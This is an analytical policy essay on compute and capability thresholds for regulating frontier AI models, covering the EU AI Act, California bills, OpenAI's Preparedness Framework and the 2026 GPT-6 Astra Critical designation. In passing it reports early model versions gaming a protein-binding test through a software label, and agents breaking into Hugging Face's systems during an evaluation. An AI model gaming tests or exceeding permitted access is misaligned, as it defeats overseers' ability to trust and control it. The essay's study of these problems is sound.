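*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. It first argues that compute is easy to count. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10^26 operations would take 53,000 of these chips about ten weeks.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the number of parameters in the model and the amount of training data. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). The Chinese model Kimi K2 has about 30 billion parameters active at any one time and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

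Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to plan for tens of thousands of chips. Some duties, such as guarding the weights against theft, can therefore begin during training, before final test results are available. Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a worse model, but it may be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less useful. A high threshold spares universities and small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million.

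The main advantage of fixed thresholds for handling successive releases is that they don't depend on a reference model, so a rival's launch can't change a new model's legal status.

Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can verify compute, but they mainly mean the companies that rent out the chips, which can see how much a customer uses without seeing its designs. A developer that owns its data centres has no such supplier. The public has to estimate compute, often from benchmark scores. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, estimates for the invented company's A3, which used 1.1 × 10^26, could fall anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26.

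### What goes into the total

The hypothetical company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train A0 and 1 × 10^25 for each update. Whether any of its models crosses the threshold depends on whether the compute for the updates is added to the compute for A0.

| Release | Original run plus updates (FLOP) | Over 10^26 if updates count? | Over 10^26 if only the original run counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 8 × 10^25 | No | No |
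| A1 | 9 × 10^25 | No | No |
| A2 | 1 × 10^26 | No (exactly on the line) | No |
| A3 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| A4 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| A5 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| A6 | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

If the compute used for updates counts toward the threshold, the rule covers A3 and every model after it. Making the updates smaller would not help the company, because sixty small updates would cross the threshold at the same total as six larger ones. If only the original training run counts, the company could keep updating A0 indefinitely without crossing the threshold, so incremental releases could escape this rule as they can a relative definition.

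Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often at other companies, so a new count for every version would be a heavy burden. These were good reasons in 2024. But each invented update adds 12.5% of A0's original compute, within the range they reported, and six add 75%.

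The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. One of the Act's recitals counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards that total. California's SB 53 also adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original training run.

Under the final version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. None of the invented updates qualifies, because A0 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and so isn't a covered model.

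Suppose instead that A0 had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Each update would still use only a third of the compute needed to create a new covered model, but the updates since A0 would together reach that threshold of 3 × 10^25 at A3. The bill's wording could support counting the updates separately or together. Like a relative definition, the bill would have needed to specify whether to measure from the last release or from the last model that triggered the rule.

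The fine-tuning threshold was also very high for its time. By Heim and Koessler's figures, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would typically have taken about 10^24 operations. Even fine-tuning that used 14% of the original training compute would have been less than half of the bill's threshold.

The bill's cost floors also made its compute threshold less certain. To be covered, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations also had to cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* assumed that any such model would cost more than that. But Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million for a model just over the threshold, based on cheap chip rental, which would have left it exempt. The floor would also have exempted more models over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power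 per dollar of AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, which halves the cost of the same training run.

### Too many models and too few

No model on the market exceeded the executive order's threshold when it was set. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first to do so. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, a few weeks after the order was revoked. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

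Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, the computing power a dollar buys and how long runs last. In its central scenario, the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest roughly as they had been since 2010, extrapolated the number of notable models released each year, and counted how many would exceed the threshold.

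Forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold depend heavily on how much companies spend and how many keep up with the leaders. Epoch's cautious scenario gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and its aggressive scenario gives about 80. By 2030, the two scenarios give 61 and 528. Another forecast from 2025, using the same dataset and a similar method, gives 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Both forecasts extrapolate from past trends, so a power shortage or a change in export policy could make them wrong.

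Epoch's figures may also be too low for a regulator's purposes. Epoch counted only models that were publicly known and notable, for instance because they were widely cited or expensive to train. It also treated all versions that share a pre-training run as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, count once. This method would count the invented company's seven releases as one model. A law that treats each release separately could cover several times as many models as Epoch's figures suggest.

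Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, and that developers of harmless models will have to pay for audits and risk frameworks. The cost is real, although California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. But the number of models above a threshold isn't in itself a reason to raise it. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help with a serious cyberattack, it can still do so when two hundred others can too. The better argument for raising the threshold is that tests have found models just above it to be harmless, or that a regulator with limited staff has to concentrate on the worst cases.

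The same threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. If methods become *g* times as efficient every year, after *t* years a developer needs only 10^26 / *g*^*t* operations to match what once took 10^26. The compute needed falls tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years. Estimates of *g* vary widely, so the table uses two values and counts years from the executive order of October 2023.

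| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a tenfold saving | Compute needed in October 2026 to match a 10^26 run of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Real progress is less steady than this and differs between tasks. Still, at either rate, a model as capable as those the order was written for would by now need less training compute than both the American and EU thresholds.

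After A6, the invented company might train a new model from scratch with methods three times as efficient. Matching A6 would take about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, less than half the amount that brings a model into scope, and none of the compute used to train the earlier models would count towards the new model's total. Heim and Koessler describe gains in efficiency as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is fair to the developers, but the new model would be no safer than one designed to avoid the threshold.

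A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but this would worsen the other problem by covering more models. In the 2025 forecast for the end of 2028, a tenfold lower threshold covers about twice as many models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already listed 33 models it estimated were above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and a better understanding of existing models are reasons to raise it.

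### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new GPT model used more training compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual increase at roughly a hundredfold and calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Instead, OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch attributes the drop to OpenAI's choice to use a smaller model and focus on post-training, including reasoning training.

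The stronger model was therefore probably trained with less compute. A legal compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted its more capable successor. OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" despite its size, because its results were weaker, but a compute threshold ranks it above its successor.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the 10^26 FLOP line falls between OpenAI's two models. Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the line. A comment under the LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts Kimi K2 and an updated DeepSeek-R1 at about 3 × 10^24 each, "100x-200x less than GPT-4.5", which implies 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, well above the line. Epoch was confident about which of the two OpenAI models used more compute, but not about the exact amounts.

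A compute threshold would have been more helpful in the dispute over GPT-4.1. Epoch lists the model as probably above 10^25 FLOP, though it marks this judgement as speculative and gives no figure. If OpenAI's commitments had used that threshold, OpenAI could have settled the dispute by publishing the model's training compute, and the comparison with o3 would have been irrelevant.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggest that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future techniques. But they doubt that it would let models skip whole generations and match ones pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 doesn't clearly refute this, since the gap in pre-training compute between it and GPT-4.5 may have been much smaller than that. It does undermine the advice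 to count only pre-training, because when a company puts a large share of its effort into later stages, leaving them out can hide much of what made the model good.

Even a total that includes every stage of training omits the compute a model uses when it runs. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer before answering, and the developer can raise the limit on how long it works after release without any new training. Raising the limit doesn't change how a rule based on training compute classifies the model.

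Distillation also separates compute from ability, because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Maldonado adds two related techniques: pruning, which removes parts of a model that contribute little, and quantization, which stores its weights less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision when the state adopted California's wording. If a company distilled A6 into a small model using 10^24 operations, whether the small model met the threshold would depend on whether the law also counted the compute used to train A6 or to produce its answers.

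Epoch expected GPT-6 to again use more compute than its predecessor, so GPT-5 may have been an exception caused by a sudden shift towards a new kind of training. Large differences in compute still closely track differences in ability, and a model trained with 10^26 operations will almost always beat one trained with 10^22. But compute is a much weaker guide to ability for models near the threshold, where the legal question arises.

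### The supercomputer limits

The supercomputer export controls that the Clinton administration repeatedly had to relax also relied on a fixed measure of computing. Officials worried that foreign governments would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes, so they required a licence to export any machine above a limit set in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The figures below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress.

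| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Exports that needed a licence above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for anyone else | To China, Russia, India, Pakistan and similar destinations |
| February 2000 | 6,500 and 12,300 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same, for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

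The limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia rose 27-fold in six years. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer. The last increase in the table reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of these chips reached exactly 190,000 MTOPS.

Updating the threshold was slow. A 1997 law required the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the level at which sales had to be reported to the government, then wait six months before the increase took effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In July 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, the White House planned to review some limits every six months. By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to abolish the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but the law required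 him to keep them.

Buyers also got around the limit by linking several permitted computers into a cluster that did the work of a forbidden one. This closely resembles a series of small releases. A congressional committee found in 1999 that users in China were doing this. A 1995 study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense had already concluded that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for control.

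The measure itself, MTOPS, was also flawed, and raising the limit couldn't fix that. GAO's *Export Controls* noted in 1998 that MTOPS described a machine's raw speed, not how well it performed on any particular job. The US government dropped the measure in 2006 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. The bureau found that MTOPS had failed to keep pace with changes in computer design and treated clusters of cheap processors as equal to specially built machines that mattered far more for national security. Its replacement counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave specialised processors three times as much weight as others.

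Training compute could also become a poor measure of ability. If the threshold of 10^26 operations becomes outdated, a legislature can replace it, though slowly. But if ability comes increasingly from better methods, distillation and more computation at the time of use, no threshold will stay right for long.

The comparison with export limits is less useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a training compute threshold. Officials kept raising the export limits partly because foreign buyers could get similar machines elsewhere, which made refusing to sell them pointless. But requiring a company to test its model for dangerous abilities is still useful when other companies sell similar models.

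### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that compute was never meant to measure danger. It correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with ability, which correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is strong. They propose that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and that the test results should decide which safeguards the model needs. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

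Describing a compute threshold as a first filter, to be followed by more precise tests, is a strong reply to the complaint that it covers too many models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and a round of tests, and can then drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. The reply is much weaker against the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because a model the filter misses doesn't get the more precise tests.

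In 2026, a fixed compute threshold still works for its intended case, a developer starting an unusually large training run from scratch. A run of 10^26 operations is expensive, its developer can anticipate it, and regulators would want to know about it even if the resulting model disappointed. No benchmark can give them that advance warning. Compute is a poor filter for updates, distilled models and models that gain most of their ability after pre-training, unless the law counts all the training that contributed to a model. Even then, it can miss gains from better methods.

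Heim and Koessler warned that compute would become less useful if pre-training mattered less, and suggested combining it with capability tests or with the number of people using a model. They also wanted developers to retest improved versions periodically and whenever these amounted to a new model family. Retesting would catch much of the drift from A1 to A6 if A0 had been above the threshold. But A0 is below it, at 8 × 10^25, and they recommend counting only pre-training compute, so the company would never have to run the first test.

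Maldonado goes further, proposing that Congress require a definition based on dangerous capabilities and updated regularly to cover only a relatively small number of models. Testing for these capabilities would address the problems that GPT-5 and distillation pose for compute thresholds. But keeping the group small would make the definition relative again, because models would drop out whenever enough better ones appeared.

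## Fixed thresholds of capability

A capability threshold applies regardless of how a model gained its abilities, so it avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. The developer compares each new model with a written description, so the threshold doesn't need a reference model either.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two levels of capability in each of three areas. A model at the High level significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

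| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
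| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

### Baselines with a date

Some of these levels still involve a comparison, but with the tools available at a fixed date. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 30% with a rival's current model and 32% with a new model. The new model improves on the rival's by only 2 points, but on the 2021 tools by 30. If the baseline were updated to include each new release, a developer could call its model harmless because a rival had already released a similar one. With the 2021 baseline, the increase stays at 30 points however many rivals release similar models.

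The 2024 baseline also catches gradual acceleration. If OpenAI's research sped up by 50% every year, it would never show a fivefold increase over the previous year, but it would reach a fivefold increase over 2024 in four years, since 1.5^4 is about 5.1.

The cybersecurity levels have no date, and "hardened" presumably refers to the defences in use at the time, so this threshold rises as software makers fix their products. Stronger defences are a better reason for the threshold to rise than a rival's launch, because they reduce the danger from a given model.

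Baselines tied to a particular date get harder to measure as time passes. To compare novices using a model with novices using only the tools of 2021, researchers would have to keep a control group away from AI, including the AI answers in search engines. Even then, the volunteers would retain what they had learnt from chatbots since 2021.

### The invented series against a fixed line

Suppose the invented company's rule requires safeguards for any model that scores above 110 on the general scale. A3, at 109, is just below the threshold, and A4, at 112, is above it. A4 needs safeguards even though the rival has a 116-point model by then, and it would need them whether the company reached 112 in four steps or twelve. The rule also covers every later update and the cheap 112-point model that the company might sell after A6, which would be exempt if the rule compared it with the company's own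 best model.

Measurement error can still affect the result near the threshold, and its effect depends on whether a company must show that a model is above the threshold or below it. Suppose again that scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. One company applies safeguards only if a model's measured score is above 110. A more cautious company applies them unless it is 95% confident that the model is below 110, which requires a measured score under about 106.7.

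| Release | True score | Chance of safeguards if the test must show that the model is over the line | Chance of safeguards if the test must rule this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 103 | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| A2 | 106 | 2% | 36% |
| A3 | 109 | 31% | 87% |
| A4 | 112 | 84% | Over 99% |
| A5 | 115 | 99% | Over 99% |
| A6 | 118 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The cautious company will usually act one release early, and the other will occasionally act one release late. Neither is likely to miss the crossing for long. Better tests also help the cautious company, because they let it clear safe models that a noisy test could not. Under the rolling comparison with a margin described in the third section, the company instead benefited from careless measurement.

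### Choosing which models to test

A developer knows a model's abilities only after testing it, so it needs some other rule to decide which models to test, and that rule can reintroduce the relative comparison. OpenAI's examples of releases to test, for instance, refer to "frontier" models and to "the capability frontier". If the invented company finds that A0 is 10 points below the threshold and then dismisses each 3-point update as too small to test, A4 will cross the threshold unnoticed.

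Compute could instead determine which models are tested. OpenAI uses it for legal purposes in a separate document from May 2026, which OpenAI (2026) introduced as explaining how its practices fit new California and EU laws. But according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's safety framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Staff judgement and forecasts therefore determine what is tested.

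The simplest solution is to run cheap automated tests on every model. A fixed threshold makes this easier than a relative one because the developer only has to check whether the new model has the dangerous capability. It doesn't need access to rivals' models or an agreed ranking.

### What a test score proves

Even a developer that tests every model has to decide whether the scores mean a model has reached a given capability level. OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level described in the framework. The biology results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much interpretation this decision takes.

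| Test for the High level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra refused many of the tacit-knowledge questions, so whether its result on that test is above the threshold depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI counts them as successes, which is sensible if an attacker might bypass the refusals. OpenAI concluded that three of the four results were above threshold and treated Astra as High "precautionarily", but noted that studies in real laboratories might change this assessment.

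All four indicative thresholds come from experts' scores. The framework, however, defines the High level by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, which none of these tests measures directly. OpenAI links the tests to this definition by hypothesizing that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack. This is plausible, but a model could answer troubleshooting questions better than virologists and still fail to help a novice complete the laboratory work.

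Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI was considering retiring two of the four because models had come close to the highest useful scores. It had already retired the two tests it used to identify High cybersecurity ability. Such a test can still show that a model is above a low threshold, but not how far above, which matters when there is a higher Critical threshold.

Each replacement test needs a new indicative threshold, so the threshold applied in practice can change even if the written one doesn't. OpenAI introduced three new tests for Critical biological ability and acknowledged that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for one test. New tests can also have unexpected faults. In one that OpenAI dropped, which involved picking out the proteins that would bind to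 a target, some early versions of the model worked out from a label in the test software that there was exactly one right answer.

A low test score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that testing is meant to establish an upper bound. It suggests adding a safety buffer to the results to allow for better techniques, and notes that OpenAI doesn't mention one. Such a buffer is hard to apply in practice, as Anthropic found before it gave up its own.

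### The developer as author and judge

OpenAI also writes the thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can change them. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

Vague wording gives assessors more discretion. According to the critique, the High biological level could mean helping 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or helping all of them. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached that level.

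Fixed thresholds are not permanent either. In April 2025, less than two months after rating GPT-4.5 a medium biological risk, OpenAI deleted the low and medium levels from its framework, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It also moved mass persuasion out of the framework and reduced nuclear weapons to an area for further research. These may have been good decisions, and the critique agreed with the one on persuasion. But a developer can remove a threshold before a model reaches it, so outsiders need to check the framework's text as well as the test results.

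### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

The framework faced its most demanding test so far in August 2026. The 2025 text required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet defined that standard, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

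On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had Critical cybersecurity ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and required all use of the model as an agent to be monitored. It acted on a level it could not rule out, which is the cautious option in the invented series.

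In July, OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards good results, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

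OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. The company published its reasons in *Path to Astra* (2026) and, two days later, in the system card. In the most telling trials, experts set a goal and supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. Both attacks exploited previously unknown flaws.

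The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous flagship. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI could have argued that two successes in its own laboratory were not enough. It chose the stricter reading, although that was likely to make the release slower and more expensive.

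On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced hacking abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also block legitimate work.

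OpenAI never halted Astra's development entirely, but it arguably still followed its own rule, which required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. By the time it made the designation, OpenAI had isolated its test environments, encrypted the model's weights and introduced monitoring that could interrupt dangerous activity. It judged these measures sufficient to minimise the risk. On this reading, OpenAI had met the condition for resuming work before the requirement to stop took effect.

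However, OpenAI decided both when Astra became Critical and when the safeguards were good enough. The table of thresholds doesn't cover the model's status between 7 August and 1 September, although another passage of the framework requires additional safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. OpenAI described many of the controls it had introduced, but the 2025 text sets out only a High standard for judging them, so outsiders can't check whether they met a Critical standard fixed in advance.

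OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an amended framework by mid-November 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the Astra system card used the 2025 wording of the Critical cybersecurity threshold unchanged. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but apparently did not do so in time for Astra.

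OpenAI did keep tightening its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before public release. It also cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company was holding back. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. That stop followed an incident rather than a test result. The two-week pause in the summer also followed an incident, and OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, so it's hard to tell how much of the caution came from the threshold alone.

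### When another company has already crossed the line

Rivals played no visible part in Astra's designation, but they can affect what a developer does after a model crosses a threshold. Under a marginal-risk clause, a developer judges its model by what it adds to the danger from models that others have already released. OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own safeguards in that area, provided that:

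- it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause has a reasonable purpose. If anyone can download a model that answers a dangerous question, a second company achieves little by refusing to answer it and may hinder doctors or security staff. The critique of OpenAI's framework broadly approved of the clause, partly because it might make the company more willing to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate. But the critique expressed doubt that OpenAI would stay ahead of the other developer.

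OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. The risk from other companies' models is one of the four things the Safety Advisory Group considers when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions above to this consideration.

In the invented series, A4 crosses the fixed 110-point threshold whatever the rival does. But the rival crossed it one release earlier, with a 113-point model. If the rival released that model with weak safeguards, the company could use a marginal-risk clause to apply weaker safeguards to A4, so its duties after crossing the threshold would depend on what the rival had done.

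Several developers with such clauses could raise the accepted risk in steps. Suppose the current yearly chance of a severe incident is *R*, and each developer considers an increase of up to *m* too small to be meaningful. After *k* relaxations in total, the chance can be as high as *R* + *k* × *m*. If *R* is 1%, *m* is 0.2 percentage points and four companies each relax their safeguards twice, the chance rises to 2.6%, though no company considered any of its own increases meaningful. The invented company gained 18 points in steps of 3 in the same way. Comparing every change with the risk before the first relaxation would prevent this buildup, but nobody measures that risk precisely or keeps a running total for the whole industry.

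OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far safeguards can fall. Three careful companies with OpenAI's clause might each block 95% of dangerous requests when a careless one releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. Each of the three could then drop to 61%, but they couldn't push one another below 60%. That floor would fall only if an even less careful company appeared. Without the promise, the clause would provide no such floor, and even OpenAI's version doesn't commit it to restoring its old safeguards if the careless company improves or withdraws its model.

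OpenAI didn't cite the clause when it announced Astra's designation or its release. It strengthened its safeguards instead.

### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic also began to consider rivals when deciding whether to stop developing a model. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The Edge Singapore reported that the company would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, still has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

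This condition has the same weakness as a definition based on the industry's best model. The invented company is always 4 points behind, so it would never have to pause, however dangerous its models became. If a significant lead means 5 points, its rival wouldn't have to pause either. If every developer adopted the condition, and it applied only to a developer well ahead of all the others, at most one could be required to pause at any time, and none would be in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

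Anthropic argues in its defence that stopping alone may not make the world safer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, it loses customers, influence and the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. According to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

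The change was also smaller than some headlines implied. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression of a firmer promise.

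The argument is strongest for a long pause by a company whose safeguards are better than those of the companies that would overtake it. But each company is a poor judge of whether its own safeguards are better, and any company in the race can make the same case. The argument also assumes that rivals would continue regardless, but a leading developer's decision to stop might be the clearest warning they and their governments could get.

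The case for making a pause conditional on a lead over competitors is weaker for short pauses. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and for 11 days in September. It made neither pause conditional on a lead, and it still released Astra between the two. A company that expected to need six months to make a model safe would face a much harder choice.

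## Rules that combine a relative and a fixed test

A rule can combine a relative and a fixed test, and its coverage depends on whether a model must meet both or only one. If one is enough, the rule covers models that the other test alone would miss. A developer can escape a rule that requires both if its model fails either test. The EU's AI Act combines tests in both ways.

### The EU's presumption and the right to rebut it

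The Act places its extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act combines this relative definition with its fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities unless the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, shows otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

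Every release in the invented series is above the threshold, since A0 alone took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that A0 would exceed the threshold, which it could have known before training began. Being second to its rival would not matter at this stage.

The relative test could make a difference once a provider contests the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider argue, using benchmark scores or forecasts, that its model isn't among the most advanced at the time of notification. The Commission doesn't regard "most advanced" as a fixed level. Lagging behind the best models can therefore support an exemption, but the Commission doesn't say how far behind a model must be. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines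 on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the standard as deliberately broad.

The invented company could point out that it is always 4 points behind. The Commission might answer that the second-best model in the world is still among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and A0's compute is eight times the threshold.

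If the Commission did exempt A0, the company would have to notify it again after a substantial change in any fact behind the decision. Whether later models stayed exempt would then depend largely on which facts the Commission had cited. If it had relied on A0's score of 100, the company would have to notify it again at some point as the score rose to 118. If it had relied on the 4-point gap, which would never change, A6 could stay exempt.

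The company would still find this clause harder to exploit than the White House ones, because the Commission makes the decision. The company has to produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't win an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risks those safeguards address. The Commission can also designate the model after granting an exemption.

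The relative test also covers a model that matches the leading models but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But the duty to notify currently depends on compute, so the Commission might not learn about such a model unless the provider reported it voluntarily or outside experts alerted the Commission. A dangerous low-compute model that is well behind the leading models meets neither test. The Commission could designate it only by finding that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

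### Updates by the same company

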